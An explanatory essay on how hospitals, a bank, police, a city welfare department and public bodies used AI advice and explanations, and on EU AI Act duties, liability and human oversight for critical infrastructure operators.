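Most experiments on AI advice test one person at one screen. At work, an operator who has read an explanation may need to pass it on to the next shift, to a manager who must approve an expensive action, or to an auditor months later. Other people have also shaped the explanation by deciding what the screen should show before the operator sees it.

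Researchers have followed AI advice through a hospital and a bank, which are critical infrastructure in the broad sense. They have also studied other high-stakes organisations, including a police force, a city welfare department and two national public bodies. None of these cases comes from a power grid, a water works or a transport control room. The evidence is mostly observation, interviews and documents, so it shows more about what people did with AI advice than about whether their decisions improved.

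### Unexplained advice in three radiology departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) studied 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours watching radiologists work, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews.

Three departments each had their own AI tool. All three tools were neural networks with good published results, and none included explanations with its output. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result.

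| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI showed | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes around suspected cancers | An age in years and months |
| What radiologists could examine | A detailed 3D scan with adjustable contrast, and earlier scans | Eight views of the breasts, earlier images and health records | One X-ray of the hand, and a textbook of standard images |
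| The hardest part of the task | Finding every nodule | Telling cancer from harmless tissue | Nothing especially hard |
| What radiologists did with the AI's result | Regularly used it | Mostly ignored it | Rarely changed their opinion |

In every department, the AI's results differed from the radiologist's judgement in most of the cases observed. Because the tools didn't explain their results, these differences made radiologists less certain. One breast specialist couldn't see why the software had marked some calcium deposits and not others that looked identical. In the children's department, radiologists wondered whether the AI was using the wrist bones, which some considered less reliable than the fingers.

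Only the lung specialists regularly resolved their disagreements with the AI. When it marked a spot they had not noticed, they zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan. They changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density, and checked earlier scans to see whether it had grown. Then they accepted the mark, overruled it or combined it with their own view. One doctor rejected one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps "AI interrogation practices" and report that they left the specialists less uncertain about their final judgement.

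The name is slightly misleading, because the doctors were examining the lung, and none of the steps reveals why the AI marked the spot. This worked because the mark made their hardest task much easier, which was searching a scan that can contain hundreds of small white circles of normal tissue. Searching the whole scan is slow, but checking one circle is fairly quick. In breast imaging, the software also marked a location, but the harder task was judging whether the tissue there was cancerous, and the mark didn't help with that. A bone age of "6 years 4 months" gave radiologists nothing new to examine, so they went back to the same X-ray and the same textbook.

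Workload probably mattered too. A breast radiologist typically assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Spending an extra minute per patient to investigate the AI's marks would add more than an hour and 40 minutes a day. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one breast specialist said. A lung specialist said of a similar check, "It's worth the extra time in my mind." Doctors at the hospital usually asked colleagues for a second opinion only when they were in doubt, whereas the AI gave one on every case.

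Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that whether professionals investigate AI results depends on whether the AI reduces their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how rich their other evidence is. The lung department may have had an advantage on all three, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

The study also can't show which department used its AI best. The hospital seldom learned what happened to patients years later, so it is unclear whether ignoring the breast-imaging software harmed them. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back to check an area the AI had not marked, and a colleague later judged the area benign. Giving weight to the absence of a mark might have spared the patient another visit, but a single case can't show whether doing so is safe in general.

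Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when professionals don't engage with the AI's results, the arrangement is close to automation, even though a person makes the final decision. That is true of a doctor who accepts every result without thinking, but not of one who ignores every result, because that doctor is deciding without the AI.

The research team learned from published papers that the bone-age tool's algorithm could produce a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that mattered most, but the hospital had not installed this feature. If the map was faithful to the model, the radiologists could have used it to see whether the AI was using the wrist. A leader of AI research at the hospital told the team that explanations were unnecessary as long as a tool performed well. But good performance figures were not enough for the doctors who had to reconcile the results with their own opinions.

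Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2020), in *Accounts, Accountability and Agency for Safe and Ethical AI*, use the example of breast screening to argue that colleagues work out who is accountable for a decision as they talk to each other. A radiologist can ask a colleague why a shadow looks suspicious, object to the answer and ask again. A heat map would not let an AI take part in this discussion, so if the only other opinion comes from the AI, somebody else has to answer the follow-up questions.

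### Who used explanations at a bank

Banks use software to flag payments that may involve money laundering, and investigators then examine the alerts. At one European bank that was introducing machine learning for this purpose, how people used explanations depended on how closely they worked with the system.

Data scientists and investigators worked closely with the model and used explanations to improve it and to help decide what to do about alerts. Compliance managers and auditors worked with it less closely, and used explanations mainly for oversight, documentation and showing that the bank had met its legal duties.

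Suppose the model flags a transfer because the account is new and the money left it within an hour. An investigator wants to know who received the money and whether the customer has a good reason for the payment. A data scientist wants to know whether the model flags too many new accounts. The compliance manager wants to know how many such alerts the investigators dismissed last month, and why. An auditor may pick this alert a year later and look for a recorded reason. A chart of input weights is most useful to the data scientist. The others need facts it leaves out, such as the customer's history or the investigator's conclusion.

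At the bank, people's trust in the AI system influenced whether and how they used explanations. The explanations did not produce that trust, although designers often hope they will. People who worked closely with the system came to trust it through familiarity. The interviews with air traffic controllers similarly suggested that explanations may not win over sceptics.

People's needs also changed with the amount of automation. An investigator who decides what to do about an alert needs reasons that help with that alert. If the software closes alerts by itself, no investigator reads those reasons, and the main readers are the people who supervise the system or check it afterwards. A company that switches between these arrangements should therefore redesign its explanations.

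These findings come from a single bank, and the research was part of the effort to design explanations for that bank. Other banks may divide the work differently. The pattern is still plausible for an electricity or water company, which also has staff who use a model daily and managers who see it only in reports.

### Police staff who replaced the predictions

An organisation can appoint people to translate a model's output for everyone else. The Dutch police ended up doing this after they developed software to predict where and when burglaries, car thefts and robberies were likely to happen. *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, by Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, describes the new job of "intelligence officer" that followed. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* draws on 31 months of fieldwork with these officers, whose task was to translate the predictions for police managers.

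The police software coloured squares on a map according to the risk of a crime in the coming week. Managers did not work with it directly. At first, intelligence officers passed the predictions on without interpreting them, and managers had little use for them. The officers then tried to learn more about the software and police work so that they could interpret the predictions. They became good at judging what managers needed but could not work out how the software reached its results. Eventually, they replaced its predictions with their own judgement.

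The intelligence officers may have improved the advice by replacing the software's predictions with their own, because they knew about local circumstances that the software didn't cover. The fieldwork did not test whose predictions were more accurate. Either way, the substitution would make the software hard to evaluate. Managers who saw burglaries fall after following a recommendation might credit the algorithm for an officer's choice, and data scientists might respond to a rise by trying to fix a prediction that nobody had used.

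Vatn and Grøtan warned that AI specialists could gain unusual power, but gaining it doesn't seem to require understanding the model. Intelligence officers couldn't explain the predictions, but they became influential because managers depended on them for a usable answer.

A more readable model might not have prevented this. The police software used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It had 47 predictive inputs, so an engineer could in principle have printed the weights on one page. But the data scientists found individual predictions opaque because the software processed a lot of data and rebuilt its model automatically every week. They also worked in a different building, met intelligence officers only about twice a year and rarely spoke to police managers. Readable models let engineers explain advice,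 but the organisation still has to give them a reason and an opportunity.

An infrastructure company could have the same problem if an engineer filters an AI system's suggestions before they reach the control room. Filtering may be sensible, but the operator should be able to see which suggestions came from the software, which the engineer changed and which the engineer added, so that the company can judge the software and the engineer separately.

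### Explaining a whole decision system

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which welfare recipients to re-examine for possible fraud. The model scored people using 315 inputs and led to 22 per cent of the city's fraud investigations in 2019, although it never officially left the pilot stage. The city stopped using it in 2021. Journalists later found that it performed poorly and selected people from vulnerable groups more often than expected.

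In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct how the model fitted into the city's work. Consultants interviewed recipients and recorded information about them, some of which became data for the model. A research team maintained and ran the model. Another team was responsible for selecting people for re-examination, and a separate one carried out the re-examinations. Recipients who felt the city had treated them unfairly could go to a complaints team.

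An explanation of a score would have had to pass through most of this chain to reach the person under investigation. But the city did not tell recipients when a model had led to their investigation, and it is unclear whether the officers who investigated them knew. Auditors of the system also found that nobody had clear responsibility for all of it.

Buszydlik and colleagues identified five ways the system could have gone wrong. They concluded that the best imaginable explanations could reasonably have reduced two of these five risks.

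| Risk | Could explanations reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Poor or biased data entered the model | No, though they might prompt staff to reconsider the inputs |
| Staff could not interpret or challenge a score | Yes |
| People did not know that a model was involved | No, because the city had to tell them |
| Recipients struggled to make effective complaints | Yes, by suggesting what they could change or dispute |
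| The city investigated the same people again after clearing them | No, because the process or the model had to change |

Even the two favourable cases have practical limits. The 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs, so engineers could examine only a small share of the possible interactions. When the researchers tried one method of producing counterfactual explanations, some of the results required changes to as many as 70 inputs, which is too many for anyone to act on. An explanation that a recipient had missed several appointments would be more useful, because the recipient could attend the next one or show that the record was wrong.

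The count of two out of five is Buszydlik and colleagues' judgement about one city. They based it on documents and hypothetical failures, and did not observe staff using explanations. Their claim that explanations can never deal with some of these risks is a little too strong, because a list of influential inputs might have led someone to remove a bad one. Rotterdam's experience still suggests that producing the information is not enough. The city's data scientists had ranked the inputs by importance and built tools to test the model for unequal effects on different groups, but the people who ran the model never actively used those tools.

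The method could help infrastructure companies, which already analyse how equipment and procedures can fail. In a grid company, such an analysis would cover who updates the outage records, who notices when a forecast is late, and who can stop the software if its advice becomes unreliable. An explanation of the recommended switching plan would address only some of these questions.

### Tools that organisations did not adopt

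At two Dutch national public bodies, developers had completed many AI systems that the wider organisation never deployed or adopted. This finding comes from *Elucidating a ‘black-box’ transcends explaining the algorithm* (Rajiv, 2023), a master's thesis based on interviews with 16 managers, data scientists and specialists at the two bodies.

Rajiv found that people often treated explainable AI as a single answer to obstacles that were organisational and human as well as technical. Yet the models in many public bodies are not especially complex, even when the arrangements for using and supervising them are complex. A better version of SHAP won't help much if no manager has agreed to change daily work or nobody will maintain the software.

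The three groups needed different explanations, but Rajiv argues that each group also needed to understand how the others saw the work. For example, a data scientist may regard a rise in accuracy as proof that a tool is ready, an inspector may want to know what to do when the tool contradicts a site visit, and a manager may ask who will answer complaints. Each could receive a satisfactory explanation and still not agree with the others on how to use the tool.

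These 16 interviews at two organisations are useful evidence about why projects stall, but they can't show how often a lack of explanation is the cause. A company could learn more by asking the same questions about tools its staff adopted and tools they abandoned, then comparing the answers.

### Making time to interpret advice together

People are more likely to use explanations if their organisation gives them time. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes interpreting AI output as joint work. The examples are from predictive maintenance, where software helps staff decide when a machine needs attention. Specialists discuss the output together, change how they work and refine the rules used to improve the system.

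Of the cases here, machine maintenance is the closest to the work of an infrastructure company, since power stations, railways and water works have to do it too. Responding to a warning about a pump might require one person who knows the pump, another who knows which sensors are unreliable and a manager who can decide whether to shut the pump down. An explanation that shows an unusual vibration gives them something to discuss, but it can't show whether a repair is worth the interruption.

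The discussion also produces information that can help when a similar anomaly occurs. The Boxberg power station's display of similar past anomalies, for example, depends on staff recording what caused each one. This takes only a few minutes, but if nobody is responsible for it, the next operator sees a similar pattern without learning what caused the earlier one.

Herrmann points out that management rules work only to the extent that staff make them part of everyday practice. If a rule requires operators to read every explanation, they may therefore click through most of them without reading. Staff need a habit that fits the job, such as discussing doubtful AI advice at a shift handover. Herrmann also notes that giving a task to AI can create new tasks for people, and that companies should count these when they estimate how much time the AI will save.

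Regular reviews can take less staff time than reading every explanation. If five people meet for half an hour a week, they spend 130 hours a year in total. If one person spends an extra minute on each of 100 cases a day, they spend more than 400 hours over 250 working days. A weekly review comes too late to stop a bad decision that day, but reviewers can spot a repeated fault that no single case would show. Staff could then focus their checks during the shift on urgent decisions, unfamiliar situations and advice that conflicts with other evidence.

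Herrmann derives ten patterns for organising joint interpretation from two case studies and presents them as possible variations, not as best practice. The case studies don't show that joint interpretation reduces failures. A company could test this by introducing joint reviews at some of its sites first and comparing repair records, false alarms and breakdowns with those at the other sites.

### What handovers leave out

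Detail can disappear whenever one person summarises an explanation for another. In the earlier overload example, the SHAP chart attributed the risk partly to the wind forecast and partly to an outage on a neighbouring line. The operator might write "high risk, wind and outage" in the shift log. The manager might then report a "weather-related risk", and a monthly summary might count the event under "weather".

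Each description is roughly true, but the monthly summary no longer shows that the company might have reduced the risk by repairing the line sooner. A short statement such as "risk falls below 30 per cent if the line returns" would be passed on more reliably than a list of input weights, because each reader could see why it mattered.

Summaries also tend to leave out doubts. If the operator suspected that the outage record was out of date, the word "weather" gives the manager no reason to check the record. A handover note should therefore include the reason for the decision and anything the sender did not verify.

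Information also has to get back to the developers. In Rotterdam, a finding of "no fraud" should have made another investigation less likely, but the city investigated some people several times while the model was in use. In the US hospital, the radiologists' objections did not automatically change the tools, because approved clinical AI systems could change only through updates that regulators had also approved. A lung specialist could dismiss the same false alarm every week without making it less likely to return. Someone had to collect such errors, decide which ones mattered and send them to the supplier.

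### Explanations written for auditors

If one document has to serve both auditors and operators, details added for auditors, such as which version of the software was running, may make it harder for operators to find the sentence they need.

Staff may also write differently when they expect outsiders to read their words. One Dutch police officer added a note to a burglary report saying that the victim came across as unstable. He meant it only for colleagues, but the system automatically sent the report to the victim, who complained, and the officer almost lost his job. The note had nothing to do with AI, but an operator who hears a story like that might stop recording doubts about the software's advice.

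Companies could reduce this problem by keeping two records. The software can automatically save its inputs, version, advice and explanation. The operator then adds a sentence about what influenced the decision and what remained uncertain. The automatic record should preserve exactly what appeared on the screen, because generating the explanation again later may give a different result. Staff should know before they start writing who may use these records to assign blame, which is partly a legal question.

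Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that professionals might investigate AI results more carefully if they had to explain why they overruled one. That could help, but it would also make agreeing quicker than disagreeing. If an operator can accept a switching plan with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, avoiding the paperwork becomes a reason to accept, especially near the end of a busy shift. A fairer rule would require an equally short reason for either choice, or require reasons for a random sample of decisions, whether or not the operator agreed with the AI. Reviewers could then look for weak reasons for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it.

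## Who answers for a decision made with AI advice

Suppose an operator accepts a recommended switching plan and a town loses power the next day. People will ask who is accountable, and they may mean any of three things. A supervisor or regulator may be entitled to the operator's reasons. Investigators may need to establish what the software displayed and what the operator knew and did. Someone may also face consequences, such as discipline, a fine or a claim for damages.

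The plan might have failed because nobody had updated the outage record, so the software treated an out-of-service line as available. In that case, the explanation on the screen gives the operator part of a reason for choosing the plan, which appeared to have the lowest line loading. If the company saved the explanation, investigators can also use it to see how the software treated the line. But it doesn't settle who should bear the consequences. That depends on whose job it was to update the record, whether the operator should have checked it and whether the supplier should have built in a warning. Investigators would have to look for the answers in job descriptions, contracts and the law.

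The explanation gives only part of the reason for the decision. It covers why the software recommended the plan, but only the operator can say why the recommendation seemed good enough to act on.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two categories of these systems. The first is AI in regulated products that need an independent safety assessment, and the second is AI with a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Point 2 of Annex III covers critical infrastructure, but only safety components.

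In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the new definition, as reported in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

According to McCann FitzGerald, the Commission's draft guidelines from May add that a system falls under point 2 only if the company using it is a designated "critical entity" under the EU's resilience directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company and not at a small local one. Customers don't have to disclose that they are designated, so the supplier may not know, though customers can demand high-risk compliance in the purchase contract.

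The draft examples for electricity on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page are hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for an operator to check, because it then only enriches the operator's decision-making. Yet an operator who checks an anomaly may well be deciding about grid stability.

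A tool that warns of an impending outage is also outside the category, even if the operator switches loads in response. The Commission reasons that a false warning would not itself cause an outage, but overlooks missed warnings, which become more dangerous as operators come to depend on the tool.

The draft uses the fact that infrastructure can function without a system as a reason both for and against calling that system a safety component. A recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. The Commission accordingly treats a system that spots overweight objects on weak bridges as an extra safeguard, comparable to an emergency button. But it excludes some traffic-analysis and maintenance tools partly because the infrastructure can function without them.

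It is therefore unclear how the Commission would classify a tool that recommends switching plans. The tool resembles the high-risk anomaly detector because it supports decisions about where power flows. But it also finds cheap and convenient plans, and the draft excludes systems that merely optimise. Software that searches calculated power flows without a trained model may not even be an AI system under the Act.

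Final guidelines might resolve some of this. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission's website still presents the guidelines as a draft. The final version won't be law, but Secure Privacy expects regulators to use it as a starting point.

The final version will also have to fit the amended Act. For example, the draft excludes forecasts of grid imbalances, although the Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability. Under the amendments, a system used only to optimise performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception might cover some of these forecasts. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028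 as the start date for the new rule on optimisation, eight months after the duties for infrastructure start to apply.

### When the duties start, and for whom

The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed and advises companies not to expect another delay, even if technical standards are late.

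Most of the harmonised standards are late. A company that follows one can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one had come out for high-risk systems, covering quality management at companies that supply AI. For human oversight, companies can meanwhile consult official guidelines, such as one from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor.

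Older systems may be exempt from the duties. The Act covers a system that was in service before the start date only if its design later changes significantly, though systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company that installs a high-risk tool in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet the duties for that tool.

Other critical services come under different parts of the Act, or largely outside it.

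| Use of AI | Treatment under the Act | Right to an explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure | Annex III, point 2, from 2 December 2027 | No |
| Credit scoring and emergency patient triage | Annex III, point 5, from 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Medical devices that need an independent assessment | Product route, from 2 August 2028 | No |
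| Civil aviation and rail | Product route, but mostly left to each sector's own law | No |
| Tools used only for cyber security | Not safety components | No |

The last row means that a security operations centre's alert classifier can fall outside the critical-infrastructure category even if it helps protect a power grid from attack. In banking, Annex III covers credit scoring but exempts software that detects financial fraud.

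### What the Act asks of suppliers and users

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions to the deployer must state how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

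A provider may therefore be able to comply without offering SHAP charts or similar explanations. For a tool that recommends switching plans, a clear statement that the calculation ignores voltage could help an operator more than a chart would. The Act's requirement for such a statement is also much firmer than any requirement for a chart.

Article 14 covers human oversight. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables overseers to:

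- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- reject or override its output
- stop it safely

These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no standard for how often overseers must catch wrong advice. Knowing about automation bias also does not guarantee that people will resist it. In the flight-simulator experiment, most pilots who received the bad recommendation followed it, even though researchers had told them about the software's limits. A company could therefore certify that every operator was trained without having evidence that any of them would notice a bad plan.

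The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer finds that the system may present a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. A grid company that builds a tool for its own control room is both provider and deployer, so it has the duties of both.

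The requirement for authority and support is the most promising part, because it concerns the conditions under which people work. But a company can easily reduce it to paperwork. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that some teams just point to an organisational chart. It would prefer them to name a reviewer, specify what that person may decide and what should trigger an intervention, and record what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

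*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the EU discussion site Futurium, likewise distinguishes a record that oversight took place from evidence of what it involved when the decision was made. A log may show that an operator approved a plan at 9.14 pm, but not how long the plan was on the screen, which warnings came with it or whether the operator had a realistic alternative.

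Six months is also a short time to keep the logs needed to reconstruct a decision, since a court case can start years later. It is the Act's minimum, and an infrastructure company has good reason to keep logs for as long as someone could bring a claim.

The deployer must also report serious incidents immediately. These include deaths, serious harm to health and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A company might argue that a four-hour blackout isn't irreversible and so doesn't qualify, unless it also harmed someone or caused serious damage.

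### Who can demand an explanation

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person has a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A list of input weights would not be enough by itself, because the deployer has to explain the decision.

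Article 86 expressly excludes critical-infrastructure systems under point 2. If a company uses AI to decide which districts to disconnect during a shortage, someone who depends on medical equipment at home can't use the article to ask why their street lost power. One possible justification is that such decisions concern a network and affect thousands of people at once, which makes individual explanations impractical. The company still needs to explain publicly how it sets its priorities.

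A patient whose doctor uses an AI medical device has no right to an explanation under Article 86 either, because the article covers only Annex III systems. Professionals who decide on credit and welfare are therefore much more likely than those in control rooms or hospitals to have to explain an AI-assisted decision under this article.

Data-protection law separately gives people a right to an explanation when software automatically makes a significant decision about them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who could not get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not suffice. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how different data would have changed the result. This is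 very close to a counterfactual explanation, which has a clear use in such cases.

### Aviation and industrial control systems

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two kinds of explainability according to who needs the explanation. Operational explainability is for the person using the system, such as a pilot or controller, who needs relevant information at the right moment. Development and post-operations explainability is for the engineers who build the system, the authorities that certify it and the investigators who examine an accident.

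This distinction fits the evidence from air traffic control, where the controllers interviewed wanted explanations mainly for reports, supervisors and learning. It also fits the difference between giving a reason during a shift and reconstructing a decision later. EASA's guidance also asks for recorded data. Without it, investigators could explain how the model works in general but not what it did on a particular day.

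According to the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to products under aviation and rail law, and Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86 are not among them. EU lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write new rules for those sectors.

The closest equivalent for power stations, water works and factories is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025). Operational technology means the computers that control physical processes. The US cyber security agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance with agencies from several other countries, including the UK, Germany and Canada.

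The agencies advise companies to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether AI suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and safe ways to fail. They are especially wary of letting large language models make safety decisions, and they treat functional safety as a human responsibility. The advice is voluntary, and because it focuses on security, it gives less detail than EASA's guidance on who needs which explanation. But it covers many systems outside the AI Act's narrow definition, and it goes beyond explanations to address what happens when the AI fails. If the plant can return safely to manual control, safety depends less on a tired operator spotting an error.

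### The overseer who takes the blame

A rule that a person must oversee the AI can protect the public, but it can also leave that person to take the blame when the system fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator nearest to an automated system may be held morally and legally responsible for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

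One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States. A relief valve stuck open and reactor coolant escaped. A lamp on the control panel suggested that the valve was shut, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to shut it. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Blaming the accident on operator error alone leaves out the designers' misleading display.

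The same could happen with an AI explanation. If a chart makes a bad plan look sensible and the operator accepts it, the company's records will show that a trained person saw the reasons and approved the plan. An explanation that nobody had time to read is also risky for the operator, because if it contained a sign of the fault, a lawyer could argue that the operator had fair warning.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) extends the criticism to regulation. Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. The policies may also do harm, because an official can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.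 The public would then be able to review the agency's case.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that this evidence counts more against nominal overseers than against capable ones. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say that an overseer must be able to change the outcome, have suitable access to information about the system and the situation, have enough self-control to act on it, and intend to do the job properly. Someone who approves a recommendation every few seconds with no other source of information does not meet the first two conditions, however conscientious they are.

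By this standard, some infrastructure operators are fairly well placed. TenneT's operators, for example, have time to examine line loadings and can reject every option. They might still miss a subtle error, but oversight is more likely to work when people have time, authority and an independent way to check.

Green's demand for evidence still applies, and an infrastructure company could meet it by planting errors in simulator sessions. If most operators miss the errors, their oversight is not a real safeguard, and it would be unfair to discipline an operator for missing a similar error in live operation.

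### How the public assigns blame

Experiments with mock jurors suggest how people would judge a professional who follows or overrides AI advice. The experiments are from medicine, where lawsuits over individual decisions are common.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. People judged the doctor more favourably for accepting a recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it, but the doctor gained no similar advantage by rejecting a recommendation of unusual care.

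In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), more than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
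| The AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |

Radiologists who had overruled a correct AI got clearly more blame than those who had worked without one. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, the blame was not significantly lower than it was without AI. The software could therefore make a radiologist's legal position worse but gave little protection, which roughly fits Elish's argument.

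When participants also learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell from 73 to 49 per cent in the brain-bleed case, but much less in the lung-cancer case. An infrastructure company that records how often its AI tool is wrong may therefore help its staff defend a reasonable decision to overrule it.

The experiments used short written stories. Real jurors hear experts and lawyers and discuss the case with each other, and a claim over a blackout would usually target the company, not the operator. The experiments also left out explanations, so they can't show whether a displayed explanation would increase the blame. They do suggest an incentive that Article 14 doesn't address. An operator who expects more blame for wrongly overruling the AI than for wrongly following it has a reason to follow it even when in doubt. A manager can weaken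 that incentive by judging both kinds of mistake by what the operator could have known at the time.

Liability law may move some of the cost to suppliers. According to agentliability-eu's *Future Proof The Authority Stack*, a website on liability for AI agents, EU countries must put a new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats AI software as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving that the maker was careless. Claimants can also get access to evidence, and in some circumstances a court may presume that the product was defective. Saved logs and explanations could then be important evidence of whether the software, its data or its user was at fault. The directive protects individuals, so a factory that lost a day's production would have to rely on its contracts or on national law.

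### Whether reliability is enough

Some philosophers and doctors doubt that explanations are necessary when a system has a long record of good advice. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors were justified in using these drugs because trials and experience showed that they helped. London argues that it makes sense to judge AI the same way, by demanding careful evidence that it is accurate and reliable for a defined purpose. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar practical conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable AI in health care* (2021). They consider current explanation methods too unreliable to justify individual decisions and would put the effort into thorough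 validation instead.

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues for the opposing view that people subject to the decisions of powerful institutions need to understand the rules so that they can plan, spot mistakes and object to unfair treatment. A bank's model could be 99 per cent accurate and still refuse someone a loan because of another person's debt. The applicant can correct the mistake only if they learn that the debt was the reason. The European Commission's *AI Act* page justifies regulation on similar grounds, saying that if nobody can find out why an AI system made a decision, it may be hard to tell whether it disadvantaged someone unfairly.

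The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. A proven record is a better reason to trust a forecast of tomorrow's river level than a chart of input weights, and nobody is owed an explanation of the forecast. When a company refuses someone credit or reports them for fraud, it owes them a reason they can check and dispute, however accurate the system is on average. Choosing which districts to disconnect in a power shortage falls between these cases, because it depends on both physical limits and whose needs come first. Residents have a fair claim to know how those needs are prioritised, but they don't need to know how the model calculates power flows.

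The argument from reliability is also harder to make in critical infrastructure, because the failures that matter most are rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a tool gives dangerous advice less than once in 1,000 decisions, a company would need about 3,000 independent decisions without a dangerous recommendation. At one decision per evening, that takes more than eight years. During that time the supplier will probably update the software, and new wind farms and power lines will change the network, so the early results will no longer describe the system in use.

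Aspirin stayed the same while doctors gathered evidence about it, but software can change, so the comparison with drugs is less reassuring. A company can build a record sooner by testing the tool on past days and simulated faults, but the simulations cover only the faults its engineers think to include. Until the tool has a long record, an independent check on each recommendation, such as a full power-flow calculation that includes voltage, is a better reason to act on the advice than the tool's average accuracy or its explanation of how it reached the answer.
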